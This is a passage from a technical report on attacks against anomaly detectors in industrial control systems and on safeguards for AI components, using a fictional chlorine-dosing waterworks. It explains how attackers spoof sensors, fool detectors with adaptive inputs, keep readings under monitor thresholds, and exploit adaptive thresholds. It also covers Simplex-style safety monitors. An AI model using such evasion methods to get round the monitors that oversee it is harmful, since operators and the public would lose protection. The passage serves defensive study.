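| All sensors, by replay | 0% | 7% |
| All sensors, iterative | 14% | 7% |
| All sensors, learned | 14% | 31% |
| Sensors on one PLC, by replay | 36% | 64% |
| Sensors on one PLC, iterative | 34% | 12% |
| Sensors on one PLC, learned | 34% | 36% |

Replay works best for an attacker who controls every sensor, because the old readings agree with one another, and it is less reliable when the attacker controls only some. When researchers chose which BATADAL sensors to replay, they generally caused more alarms than with no concealment until they controlled 40 of the 43. The other methods preserve the relationships between sensors better. Authenticating even some sensor messages makes the detector more useful because it reduces the number of readings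 an attacker can falsify.

The learned method needed only sixteen hours of normal readings from WADI to cut the detection rate to 24%, and it computed each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds. The researchers also tried five manipulations on the running testbed. The detector caught four when they were not hidden, and none when the researchers hid them by applying either the iterative or the learned method to all the sensors. Five manipulations is a small sample, but the result shows that the attack is fast enough for a real plant.

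Detectors of other types can be even easier to fool. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) attacked four published detectors that used system identification, data mining and simpler forms of machine learning. They fed the detectors old recordings, random noise with the right average and spread, or each sensor's average value repeated. Three of the four detectors were vulnerable, and in some cases the constant value reduced the detection rate to zero. A detector that checks only whether a reading is in its normal range will accept a constant value within that range, though an operator who looked at the chart would probably notice the flat line.

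Erba and Tippenhauer suggest testing whether a detector really checks that related sensors agree, that each signal changes plausibly over time, and that the signal's noise has the usual statistical pattern. The attacks succeeded against detectors that had appeared to check some of these properties.

### An attacker who learns the process

Replayed readings do not respond to new commands. If the controller raises the chlorine dose but the reported chlorine level follows an earlier day's pattern, the residual (the difference between the predicted and reported levels) reveals the replay. An attacker can avoid this by learning how the process responds and faking readings to match.

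Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analyse a simple plant whose state changes according to *X*ₖ₊₁ = *aX*ₖ + *U*ₖ + *W*ₖ. Here *X* is the state, *U* is the command and *W* is random disturbance. The controller knows *a*, but the attacker doesn't. The attack has two phases:

1. The attacker watches the readings and commands without changing anything, and estimates *a*.
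2. She takes over the equipment and sends the controller readings from her own simulation, which uses her estimate and responds to the controller's commands.

The controller checks whether the variance of its residuals matches that of the normal disturbance. Any error in the attacker's estimate increases the residual variance. Suppose the disturbance has a variance of 1, the readings have a mean square of 4, and the controller tolerates a difference of 0.1. Over a long test, the attacker avoids detection if her estimate is within about 0.16 of the true value. With ordinary least-squares fitting, 100 observations would typically bring the estimate within about 0.05.

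Even with a tolerance of 0.1, the researchers' formula guarantees a false-alarm probability below 5% only after 6,000 readings, which takes just over four days at one reading a minute. An attacker could do a lot of damage in that time, and a stricter test would take longer.

The waterworks would be a suitable target for this attack, because the behaviour of a plant with one main input and a fairly regular response is easy to learn. An intruder wouldn't have to wait to collect observations, since the copy of the historian in the buffer zone already contains years of readings and applied doses.

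Khojasteh and colleagues propose adding a "privacy-enhancing" signal to the commands to make the process harder for an attacker to learn. They prove that a suitable signal can lower the attacker's chance of success. However, the signal slightly disturbs the process, and it cannot protect a plant if the attacker has already learned enough from its old records.

### Secret test signals

A related defence, called dynamic or physical watermarking, adds small random changes to the commands and checks that the readings respond to them. At the works, the PLC could raise or lower the dose by 0.02 mg/L each minute in a secret random order. Genuine readings would follow these changes after a delay, but replayed readings would follow the changes made on the day they were recorded.

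*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains the test in terms of residuals. The prediction includes the effect of the current test signal, but the replayed reading doesn't, so that effect remains in the residual. The detector can then look for a correlation between the residual and the test signal, using a chi-squared or similar test.

A test signal of 0.02 mg/L takes about two hours to expose a replay with high confidence if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 mg/L and the signal reaches the probe undiminished. Doubling the signal shortens this to about 40 minutes. The real times would be longer because mixing in the pipes weakens the signal. The test would probably come too late to stop a compromised component from lowering the dose to 0.8 mg/L, which takes 40 minutes, but it could reveal an attacker who kept the dose low for days.

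A stronger watermark signal speeds up detection but worsens control, and much of the research concerns this trade-off. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, look for the best balance and describe how to find it gradually when the plant's parameters are not known in advance. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) varies a time delay in the controller instead of adding random noise. In one example, this detected attacks about as well as added noise did, with a similar loss of performance.

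Most of these results apply to linear systems, where engineers can calculate both detection and performance loss exactly. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the design to nonlinear systems by estimating how strongly a change in the input can affect the output. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) applies the idea to machines that steer by camera. Its method uses a trained model to predict how the image should change after each command, limits test signals that would endanger the task, and, when an attack seems likely, switches to a controller that ignores the camera.

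Watermarking mainly assumes that the attacker cannot see the actual commands. Khojasteh and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees them can include their effects in her false readings, and the watermark then fails. The works now sends every applied dose to the historian, which would break this assumption. It could instead send the dose without the test signal, or delay the full record by a day, but an intruder in the PLC itself would still see the signal.

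### Physical invariants

An invariant is a relationship that must hold whenever the process works properly. For a tank, the change in volume must equal the water that enters minus the water that leaves. If the clean-water tank has a base of 100 square metres, receives 500 cubic metres an hour and supplies 440, its level should rise by 1 centimetre a minute. If someone falsifies the inflow reading as 1,000, the calculated rise becomes about 9 centimetres a minute. The level gauge still shows a rise of 1 centimetre a minute, so the mismatch can be detected almost at once.

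Engineers can write such rules from physics or extract them from data. Rules from physics don't require data from every kind of weather, but somebody has to write and maintain them for each plant. They also have to tolerate some leakage and meter error, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. Rules from data take less work, but some may be coincidences. If a plant always cleaned its filters at night, a program might learn that cleaning happens only in the dark and raise an alarm at the first daytime cleaning.

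An invariant also cannot reveal an attack if the attacker controls every measurement in it. Someone who can falsify the inflow, outflow and tank level can make the equation balance while the tank overflows. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own methods, since an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can keep the residuals at zero while putting the plant in any state they choose.

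Adepu, Brasser and colleagues (2018), in *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply the same principle to a plant's programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Their system, SCADMAN, combines the programs of all the PLCs into one and simulates it alongside a model of the physical process. It then checks whether the correct programs could have produced the reported readings and commands. On a real water-treatment testbed, it caught every attack they tried, with no false alarms at its normal threshold.

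SCADMAN's result is impressive, but the attackers it faced could take over only some of the PLCs, so it could use readings from the others to detect what the compromised ones were doing. It also assumes an isolated monitoring computer and a secure connection to each PLC. The works has only one PLC, so it would have to connect a second sensor directly to the monitor to get the same benefit. Any authorised change to a PLC's program would also have to be made in the simulation, or the next correct command might raise an alarm.

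### Using several detectors

A plant might install several detectors with different models in case an attacker can fool one. The benefit depends on how the plant combines their outputs. If any detector can raise an alarm, the attacker must fool them all, but the false alarms add up. Three independent detectors with 525 false alarms a year each would produce nearly 1,600. If all three must agree, false alarms become rare, but the attacker has to fool only one.

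Different types of neural network may not help much. Erba and colleagues tested the readings they had created to fool an autoencoder on two detectors with other network designs, both trained on the same BATADAL data. The readings fooled both. The attack had made the readings look normal in general, so it didn't depend on a flaw in one design.

Detectors that rely on different evidence are harder to fool at the same time, just as sensors based on different physics are. At the works, one detector could compare the dose with the chlorine reading, another could check the tank's water balance, and a third could use the scale under the chlorine tank. Most of the cost is in the extra instruments, since the calculations are trivial. A separate detector could check the model's inputs for signs of manipulation, but it would need different methods.

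Every detector also goes out of date as pumps wear and the seasons change. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) reviews 65 papers on detectors that update themselves. Most of these detectors update either their data processing or their model, and few update both. Updating reduces false alarms from normal changes, but it exposes the detector to the poisoning described earlier.

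### Benchmark datasets and misleading scores

Much of the published evidence comes from a few datasets, the best known of which is from the SWaT plant. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) reports that the plant's operators ran it normally for seven days and then carried out 36 attacks over four days. *SRLR* (2025) states that attacks account for about 12% of the test data.

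At the works, one hour of attack in a year is about 0.01% of the data. With the same 0.1% false-alarm rate and 90% detection rate, the detector described earlier would have about 99% of its alarms be real on SWaT, compared with 9% at the works.

This problem persists in more recent evaluations. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) tested a small detector on WADI data with 162,824 attack samples and 109,092 normal ones, so 60% of the test set was attacks. *PhaseNet++* (2026) used 546 attack windows and 2,080 normal ones, or about 21% attacks. It set a threshold that about 1% of normal validation windows would exceed. At one window a minute, that rate would produce roughly 14 false alarms a day.

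A common scoring method called point adjustment can inflate results further. If a detector flags any reading during an attack, the method counts every reading in that attack as detected. Suppose every attack lasts ten minutes, with one reading a second, and a detector flags 1% of all readings at random. The chance that it flags at least one of an attack's 600 readings is 1 − 0.99^600, or about 99.8%, so its adjusted detection rate is almost perfect even though it ignores the data. On a test set with 12% attacks, about 93% of the readings flagged after adjustment would also count as correct.

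Point adjustment is partly justified, because an operator may need only one alarm per attack. But it ignores when the alarm came, and an alarm in the last second of an attack is of little use. *PhaseNet++* omits the adjustment to give a more conservative result. The effect of adjustment varies between datasets. *SRLR* reports scores with and without it for a system that regulates a power grid's frequency, and the differences were small. One recurrent network's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, rose only from 0.980 to 0.982 with adjustment.

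*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), which studies detectors trained on contaminated data, cites earlier findings that the ranking of detectors can change substantially with the metric, the tuning and the test procedure. A plant operator should therefore be wary of buying a product because it ranked first on the SWaT dataset. The dataset's recorded attacks are also fixed, so they do not adapt to a detector's threshold as the attacker that Urbina and colleagues describe would.

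Urbina and colleagues suggest using different data to measure a detector's false alarms and the damage an attack could do before it is detected. Records from a real plant are best for counting false alarms, but researchers can rarely attack a working plant. A simulation is best for measuring damage because nobody gets hurt, though its false-alarm rate is less realistic. A testbed falls between the two. The waterworks could run a proposed detector on a year of readings from its historian to count the false alarms, then attack a simulation of its pump and tank to see how far the chlorine could fall before the detector raised an alarm.

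## Detection of abnormal and adversarial inputs to the model

The dosing model at the fictional waterworks can propose a wrong dose even when every sensor reading is accurate, if its training data contained no similar readings. Comparing the readings with the physics of the process does not reveal this problem. Engineers can add a detector that examines the model's inputs and warns when the model's output may be unreliable.

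### Unfamiliar inputs, slow drift and deliberate changes

Suppose a storm raises the turbidity to 12 units, and the historian holds no reading above 8. Agogino and colleagues use the term operational design domain for the inputs that engineers designed a component to handle, and 12 units may lie outside it. Inputs inside the domain can be unfamiliar too. The National Academies note that simulated data may differ from reality, and that a model makes more errors when cases that were rare in training become common. The works should stop relying on the model while the inputs are unfamiliar, and save the readings for the next training run.

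Slow drift is harder to notice because each day's readings look much like those of the day before. A chlorine probe might foul a little every day, or the river might grow warmer over several summers. Staff should find the cause, then clean the probe or retrain the model.

An attacker, by contrast, can give the model a familiar input. If the true turbidity is 6 and the attacker reports 2, the model receives a combination of readings that appears thousands of times in its training data, and it proposes a dose that would be right for clear water. The works should isolate the source of the false readings, preserve the evidence and keep those readings out of the training data. Retraining may be the right response to drift, but here it would build the false readings into the next model.

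A detector for unfamiliar inputs usually measures how far an input lies from the training data, so it tends to miss adversarial inputs that stay close to that data. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a detector that estimates how typical an image is of the training images. They altered small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset just enough to make a neural network misclassify them. In 80% of cases, the altered photograph scored as more typical than the original.

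According to the National Academies, another weakness is that neural networks tend to learn only the features their training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network may represent it the same way as a familiar object, and a detector that relies on this representation will miss it.

Drift and attacks can also look alike. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, simulated attacks on data from 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne. Their detector took a median of 15 hours to raise an alarm when the attacker replayed old counts from five of the counters, and it missed 3% of attacks within a week. It took 79 hours and missed 26% when the attacker added an error that grew over 30 days, and the other detectors did worse.

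The researchers then ran the detector on real pedestrian counts from the pandemic, which fell by about 90% without any attack. It flagged 42% of the hours in the first month. The researchers concede that the evidence available in the first days was not enough to distinguish such a drop from a coordinated attack. An operator who gets an alarm therefore needs evidence from outside the data, such as a maintenance record or a hand-tested water sample.

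### A conformal test, step by step

Conformal anomaly detection can turn almost any measure of strangeness into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025), Laxhammar introduced the method in 2014, and Laxhammar and Falkman published an inductive version in 2015. This version is fast enough for continuous monitoring because it does most of the calculation in advance. At the works, it could run as follows:

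1. Engineers divide a set of normal readings into a training part and a calibration part.
2. They choose a nonconformity score, which is higher for stranger inputs. A simple choice is the average distance from an input to its nearest neighbours in the training part, after rescaling the four readings to comparable units.
3. They calculate and store the score of every input in the calibration part.
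4. When a new input arrives, the detector calculates its score and counts the calibration scores that are at least as high.
5. It converts this count, *c*, into a p-value, *p* = (1 + *c*)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration scores.
6. It raises an alarm if *p* is no higher than a chosen level, *α*.

Suppose the works has 19 calibration scores: 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9.

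| New input | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.8 | 10 | 11/20 = 0.55 |
| Heavy rain | 1.4 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| Storm beyond anything in the historian | 2.6 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

With *α* at 0.05, only the storm raises an alarm. A score of 26 would also give a p-value of 0.05, because the test uses only a score's rank, not its size.

The ranking limits the false-alarm rate. If the new input is normal and the 20 inputs are exchangeable, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so the chance that it ranks highest is at most 1 in 20. Exchangeable means that shuffling the inputs would not change the probability of seeing them. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that this limit is largely independent of the scoring model, so it holds for a poor score as well as a good one.

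At one test a minute, a 5% false alarm rate would still mean 72 false alarms a day. To reduce this to one a week, the works would have to set *α* at 1 in 10,080, which requires at least 10,079 calibration scores, or about a week of readings. But readings from a dry week in June would not represent November conditions well, so inputs from November would not be exchangeable with that calibration set.

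The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the works might have collected. If each set has only 19 scores, about 14% of the sets would give an actual false-alarm rate above 10%.

### Adding up evidence over time

A single p-value is weak evidence, since one normal input in 20 can produce a value of 0.05 or lower. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) combines successive p-values using a martingale, a running product whose expected value stays constant while the inputs are normal.

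The stake starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by *εp*^(*ε* − 1), where *ε* is a number between 0 and 1. If *ε* is 0.5, this factor is 0.5/√*p*. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the stake by 2.24, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.55 cuts it by about a third. Normal inputs should give independent p-values that are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The factor then averages 1, and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Six p-values of 0.05 in a row would raise the stake from 1 to 125.

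The limit on false alarms applies only to normal inputs, so it does not measure how many attacks the detector will catch. A device that ignored the readings and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would meet a 5% limit.

If an attacker knows the 19 calibration scores and keeps the score of each false input at 1.9, the p-value is always 0.10 and the test on single inputs never raises an alarm. The running product would pass 100 after 11 minutes, so adding up the evidence helps. But if she keeps the score at 1.2, the p-value is 0.25 and the product stays at 1 indefinitely. Cai and Koutsoukos average the product over all values of *ε*, which would lower her limit to about 0.9. That is still close to the middle of the normal scores, and familiar inputs of this kind can lead to very different doses.

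### Emergency braking in simulated rain

Measuring the distance to stored examples is too slow for camera images, which contain thousands of pixels. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore trained neural networks to calculate the nonconformity score. One network compresses an image and rebuilds several slightly different copies, and the score of each copy is its difference from the original. Another network maps normal images close to a central point, and an image's score is its distance from that point.

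They tested both in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A trained component uses camera images to estimate the distance, and a controller applies the brakes. The training images contained only light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. Heavier rain changed only the images, not the tyres' grip. In one run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

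The researchers ran 200 episodes, and the rain passed 20 in 92 of them. At every reported setting, the detectors caught all 92 and raised zero to two false alarms in the other 108. The average delay after the rain passed 20 was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1 second. At its initial speed, the car would travel roughly 15 to 30 metres in that time.

These results are good for 2020, but the conformal guarantee does not explain them, because successive frames resemble one another and their p-values are therefore not independent. The alarm settings also seem to have been tuned on the same 200 episodes, which would make the error counts lower than they would be on new episodes. Speed varies by method. The network that measures distance from a central point takes about 2 milliseconds per frame, while the one that rebuilds images takes 75 milliseconds to make 20 copies, longer than the 50 milliseconds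 between frames.

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested an attack in which black lines painted on the road steer a different driving model off course. The detectors flagged all 105 episodes, 69 of which ended in a crash. However, the lines were not designed to fool the detectors, and the paper reports no false-alarm count for the same corner without the lines. Cai and Koutsoukos call for research into attacks that fool the driving model and the detector at the same time.

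### Thresholds that adapt to change

Since 2020, researchers have made conformal detectors better at handling data that change over time. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasting models pretrained on many kinds of signal, so a plant with few records of its own can start monitoring immediately. The nonconformity score is the forecast error. The method learns to give more weight to past errors from conditions similar to the current ones, such as the same point in a daily cycle.

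The guarantee becomes weaker because the false-alarm rate can exceed *α* by an amount that depends on how far the weighted past errors differ from exchangeable ones, and a plant usually cannot measure that amount. The improvement on seven datasets was modest. With one of the forecasting models, the average false-alarm rate fell from 10.7% for an ordinary conformal detector to 8.4%. These results use thresholds chosen with hindsight to get the best detection score, so a plant would probably do worse.

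Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues adjust the alarm threshold, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%. On two years of pedestrian counts without attacks, the adaptive threshold gave a rate of 1.1%, compared with 2.4% for an ordinary conformal threshold. During the pandemic, the adaptive threshold settled after 19 days, compared with 88 for the ordinary one.

Adaptation can also help an attacker. The adaptation rule makes the detector less sensitive after every alarm and slightly more sensitive after every quiet hour. It treats each alarm as false, so an attack that keeps raising alarms gradually raises the threshold. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their method quickly adapts to abnormal data after flagging the change, and they present this as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms. This helps when a machine has switched to a new mode of operation, but at the works it could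 mean a few alarms on the first day of an attack and none on the second. The works should stop the adaptation after an alarm until somebody has found the cause.

### Detectors for adversarial inputs

Some detectors look specifically for inputs that an attacker has altered. Most of the research concerns images, and the detectors rely mainly on three kinds of evidence:

- **Internal activations:** these are the intermediate numbers that a network calculates between input and output. The detector compares them with the activations for normal images, or uses a second network to recognise a difference.
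- **Reconstruction error:** the detector uses an autoencoder, like some of the process detectors described earlier, and raises an alarm if it rebuilds the image badly.
- **Agreement between copies:** the detector blurs the image or randomly switches off parts of the network, then checks whether the answer changes. A normal image should usually keep its label, whereas a carefully tuned alteration may stop working.

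The works could apply the last idea by adding small random changes to the four readings and checking whether the proposed dose jumps. This would reveal narrow regions where the model gives strange answers, but an engineer can find most of them before deployment by running all 6.25 million combinations. It would not detect an attacker reporting a turbidity of 6 as 2, because the model behaves normally around 2. These detectors are therefore more useful for a system with a camera than for the dosing model.

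### Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong attack that ignored the detector, then one designed with full knowledge of it. When only the second attack succeeded, they also tested an attacker who knew the type of detector but not its exact parameters.

| Detector | Attack that ignores the detector | Attack designed for the detector |
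|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, handwritten digits | 98.5% detected | Every attack succeeded, with changes about 10% larger |
| Second network reading internal activations, photographs | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | Evaded completely, with changes still invisible |
| Typicality of internal activations, handwritten digits | Detected | Evaded, with changes that start to become visible |
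| Random switching-off of parts of the network | 75% detected on digits, 95% on photographs | 98% succeeded; on photographs, changes were about five times larger but still invisible |
| Blurring, handwritten digits | 80% of altered images stopped fooling the classifier | Succeeded without larger changes |

The original test of the detector that read internal activations greatly overstated its strength, because the 99% of attacks it caught were made with older, simpler methods. Another detector worked on handwritten digits only because the pixels at the edge of those images are almost always black, and the attacks left faint marks there. It did not work on photographs.

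The random detector was the hardest to beat. The first attack designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. The researchers then changed the quantity that the attack optimised, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. A developer should therefore not conclude from one failed adaptive attack that a detector is secure.

These results date from 2017, but recent detectors show the same weakness. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues gave a simulated attacker full knowledge of each detector and control of five counters, and set every detector to a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. None of the published detectors whose results they tabulate, including two from 2025, caught the typical attack within a week. Only their own detector caught it, after 64 hours, and only when it included a physical constraint on pedestrian flow.

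### Why detection is hard in principle

A detector, like the model it protects, is a function that turns an input into a number. An attacker with a copy of both can therefore use the gradient search described earlier to look for an input that makes the model give a wrong answer and the detector give a normal score. Text filters for language models have the same weakness.

Many researchers nevertheless assumed that it would be easier to detect an altered input than to classify it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that the difference is smaller than it seems. Suppose a detector works for all changes up to a size *d*, so that it either rejects an altered image or labels it correctly. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that labels every image correctly for changes up to *d*/2, without rejecting any:

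1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within a distance of *d*/2 for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds because the detector accepts the original image, which is at most *d*/2 from the altered one. The search may find another image first, but that image is also at most *d*/2 from the altered one and therefore at most *d* from the original. Within that distance, the detector accepts only images that it labels correctly.

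This classifier is impractical because the search would take far too long, but Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. One detector had a reported accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2.9 on a standard measure of distance. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, when the best known classifier achieved 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors he examined implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

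Most of these claims came from tests against fixed attacks. One detector was tested against an adaptive attack, but its developers claimed that it withstood changes larger than the average distance from one handwritten digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace an image of a 3 with an image of an 8.

The proof doesn't show that good detectors are impossible. The results it implies would be less surprising if extra computing time made classifiers more robust, which it might, though Tramèr knows of no way to achieve this. The proof doesn't cover patches, such as stickers on a road sign, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not behave like a distance. It also doesn't directly cover a model that outputs a dose instead of a label.

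Robust classification has improved since then but remains difficult. The National Academies reported in 2025 that the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a well-established benchmark, was not much above 70%. Claims of near-perfect detection against changes twice as large therefore deserve suspicion.

### What certification, physics and secrecy buy

Certified robustness replaces testing with a proof that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, can alter the model's answer. For the dosing model, engineers might prove that the dose never changes by more than 0.05 mg/L for each unit of turbidity. An attacker who altered the turbidity reading by 2 units could then shift the dose by at most 0.1 mg/L.

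The proof does not stop the attacker from falsifying the reading by 10 units. It also limits how much the model can respond to real changes. If a storm raised the turbidity by 4 units and the water needed 0.6 mg/L more chlorine, the model could add only 0.2 mg/L in response to the turbidity.

The results are much weaker for images than for a model with four inputs. Tramèr cites a certified classifier from 2020 that was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 photographs when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, and on 33% when the limit was 8 steps. The National Academies say that certification covers only narrow classes of attack and does not scale to large networks.

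Physical constraints, like the water balance of a tank described earlier, limit an attacker who doesn't control every measurement. As many pedestrians leave a street junction as enter it, apart from those going into or out of shops, stations and car parks. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues built this rule into a model of Melbourne's streets that estimates the pedestrian flow on each one, although counters cover only 1.2% of the street segments.

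An attacker who controlled one of the 58 pedestrian counters could make the model misplace 9.4% of all the time that pedestrians spent on the streets. A constraint based on the street map cut this to 4.3%. An attacker who controlled 20 counters could make the model misplace 62.8%, and the constraint reduced that by only 12 percentage points. The constraint has to match the real streets to work well. With five counters under attack, it reduced the damage by 39%, but by only 9% when it linked nearby points instead of following the street map.

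The true damage could be greater, because the researchers used one attack method and a better one might find more harmful readings. They also assumed that nobody had tampered with the data used to set the threshold. Even so, the estimate shows an operator how the possible damage grows with each sensor an attacker takes over.

Keeping a detector secret forces the attacker to work with a substitute. In a simulation by Carlini and Wagner, this made the attack slightly harder but did not prevent it. They gave the attacker and the defender separate halves of the training data. The attacker trained her own version of a detector that read internal activations, created images to fool it, and tried them on the defender's version. On handwritten digits, 84% of the images worked, and making the changes to them 28% larger raised this to 98%.

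A limit on queries slows an attacker who has no copy of the model, but not one who has trained a substitute on records stolen from the historian. Secrecy offers even less protection if a supplier sells the same detector to many towns, because an attacker needs to obtain it from only one.

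## Independent safety monitors and fallback to conventional control

An attacker who knows every detector at the fictional waterworks may be able to keep false inputs below all their thresholds. The works can still limit the harm if a safety monitor hands the pump over to a conventional controller, which is simpler than the model, in time. A safety monitor is a simple, separately verified mechanism that can overrule the AI component.

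### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is called the Simplex architecture, which Al-Eryani traces back to work by Seto and colleagues in 1998. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes it, a high-performance controller does the normal work, a high-assurance controller stands by, and a decision module monitors the system and switches between them. At the works, the dosing model is the high-performance controller. The high-assurance controller could be a few lines of PLC code that set a fixed dose of 2.0 mg/L. Every minute, the system would go through these steps:

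1. The model proposes a dose.
2. The monitor reads the chlorine level in the treated-water tank from its own probe.
3. The monitor calculates what would happen if the pump applied the proposal for one minute and the conventional controller then took over.
4. If the conventional controller could still keep the water within its limits, the switch passes the proposal to the pump.
5. Otherwise, the switch gives the pump to the conventional controller immediately.

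Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the conventional controller, but not the model. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers don't have to repeat this verification when the main controller changes. That would suit the works, which replaces its model twice a year. However, Hobbs and colleagues don't regard a monitor as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

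### The recoverable set of a chlorine tank

A system can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which has not crashed but cannot stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every limit. The recoverable set contains only those admissible states from which the conventional controller can keep the system safe from then on.

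Suppose the tank at the works holds 1,000 cubic metres, or two hours' flow, and mixes well. The water leaving it normally contains 0.5 mg/L of chlorine and must contain at least 0.2 mg/L. In the worst case, a compromised model stops the pump, and water without chlorine enters the tank. After *t* minutes, the chlorine level is 0.5 × e^(−*t*/120) mg/L, which reaches 0.2 mg/L after 110 minutes.

The conventional controller takes 15 minutes to raise the chlorine level. Water already in the pipe between the pump and the tank takes 10 minutes to arrive, and the new chlorine takes another 5 to spread through the tank. The monitor checks once a minute, which adds another minute. Control must therefore switch at least 16 minutes before the level would reach the 0.2 mg/L limit, when it is still 0.2 × e^(16/120), or about 0.23 mg/L. A tank at 0.21 mg/L is admissible but not recoverable, because it will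 cross the limit in about six minutes.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the tank:

| Tank volume | Time until chlorine falls to 0.2 mg/L | Latest time to switch | Chlorine level at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m³ | 110 minutes | 94 minutes | 0.23 mg/L |
| 500 m³ | 55 minutes | 39 minutes | 0.26 mg/L |
| 250 m³ | 27 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.34 mg/L |
| 100 m³ | 11 minutes | Already too late | – |

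With the smallest tank, the conventional controller could not prevent a violation even if it took over as soon as the untreated water arrived. The works would need a faster response, such as closing the outlet. The PLC's minimum dose of 0.8 mg/L would also help, because the worst inflow would then contain 0.1 mg/L of chlorine. The conventional controller could then take over at 0.48 mg/L, barely below the normal level.

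Measurement errors require a further margin. If the probe can be wrong by 0.05 mg/L, the works should switch the large tank at a reading of 0.28 mg/L. The switch would then happen between 50 and 93 minutes after the untreated water arrived, depending on the error. Some water may also cross a real tank much faster than average, so the works should measure the flow with a tracer before relying on these figures.

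*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) expresses the safety margin as the time remaining before a violation, and its rule is to switch to the fallback when one sampling interval or less is left. The rule assumes that switching is instantaneous. A plant that copied it without adding the plant's own 15-minute delay would switch only one minute before the violation.

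The conventional controller must also be strong enough to keep the system safe. In the storm described earlier, a fallback dose of 1.2 mg/L would leave no chlorine in the water, whereas a dose of 2.0 mg/L would leave 0.7 mg/L. In Al-Eryani's simulation of a mobile network, the fallback kept the network safe when an attacker's phones added two genuine sessions per period to one cell. When they added five, the network left its safe range even though the monitor measured the true load and switched correctly.

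### How a monitor differs from an alarm

The monitor responds the same way whether chlorine is falling because of a stolen key, a backdoor or a storm, so it doesn't need to detect an attack. Its threshold comes from the tank's volume, the delays and the legal limit, whereas an anomaly detector needs a model of normal behaviour, which an attacker can imitate. An attacker who knows the threshold can change the chlorine level only within the recoverable set, provided the monitor's readings are accurate.

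She can still do some harm there. If she held the tank at 0.30 mg/L for weeks, the monitor would never intervene, although the water would have less protection than usual in the pipes. The monitor also gives staff no reason to look for an intruder until it switches, so the works still needs alarms.

### Calculating the switch and switching back

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) lists three ways to decide whether a proposed command is safe. Engineers can shrink the set of recoverable states by the most the system could change in one time step. If they have an exact model of the system, the monitor can simulate one step and check that the resulting state is recoverable. If the model is uncertain, the monitor can calculate every state the system might reach in one step and reject the command if any is unrecoverable.

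For more complex systems, finding the recoverable set is the hard part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this step limits the whole switching logic. If engineers underestimate the set, the monitor will interrupt a model that is working properly. Some designs reduce this problem by using several fallback controllers. Another option is to simulate the fallback from the current state while the system runs. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they extend.

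The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. If the model regains control of the pump as soon as the tank rises above the threshold, it may push the level down again, and control will switch back and forth. A latched monitor avoids this by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. At the works, that condition could be a chlorine level above 0.4 mg/L and an operator's confirmation that somebody has found the cause.

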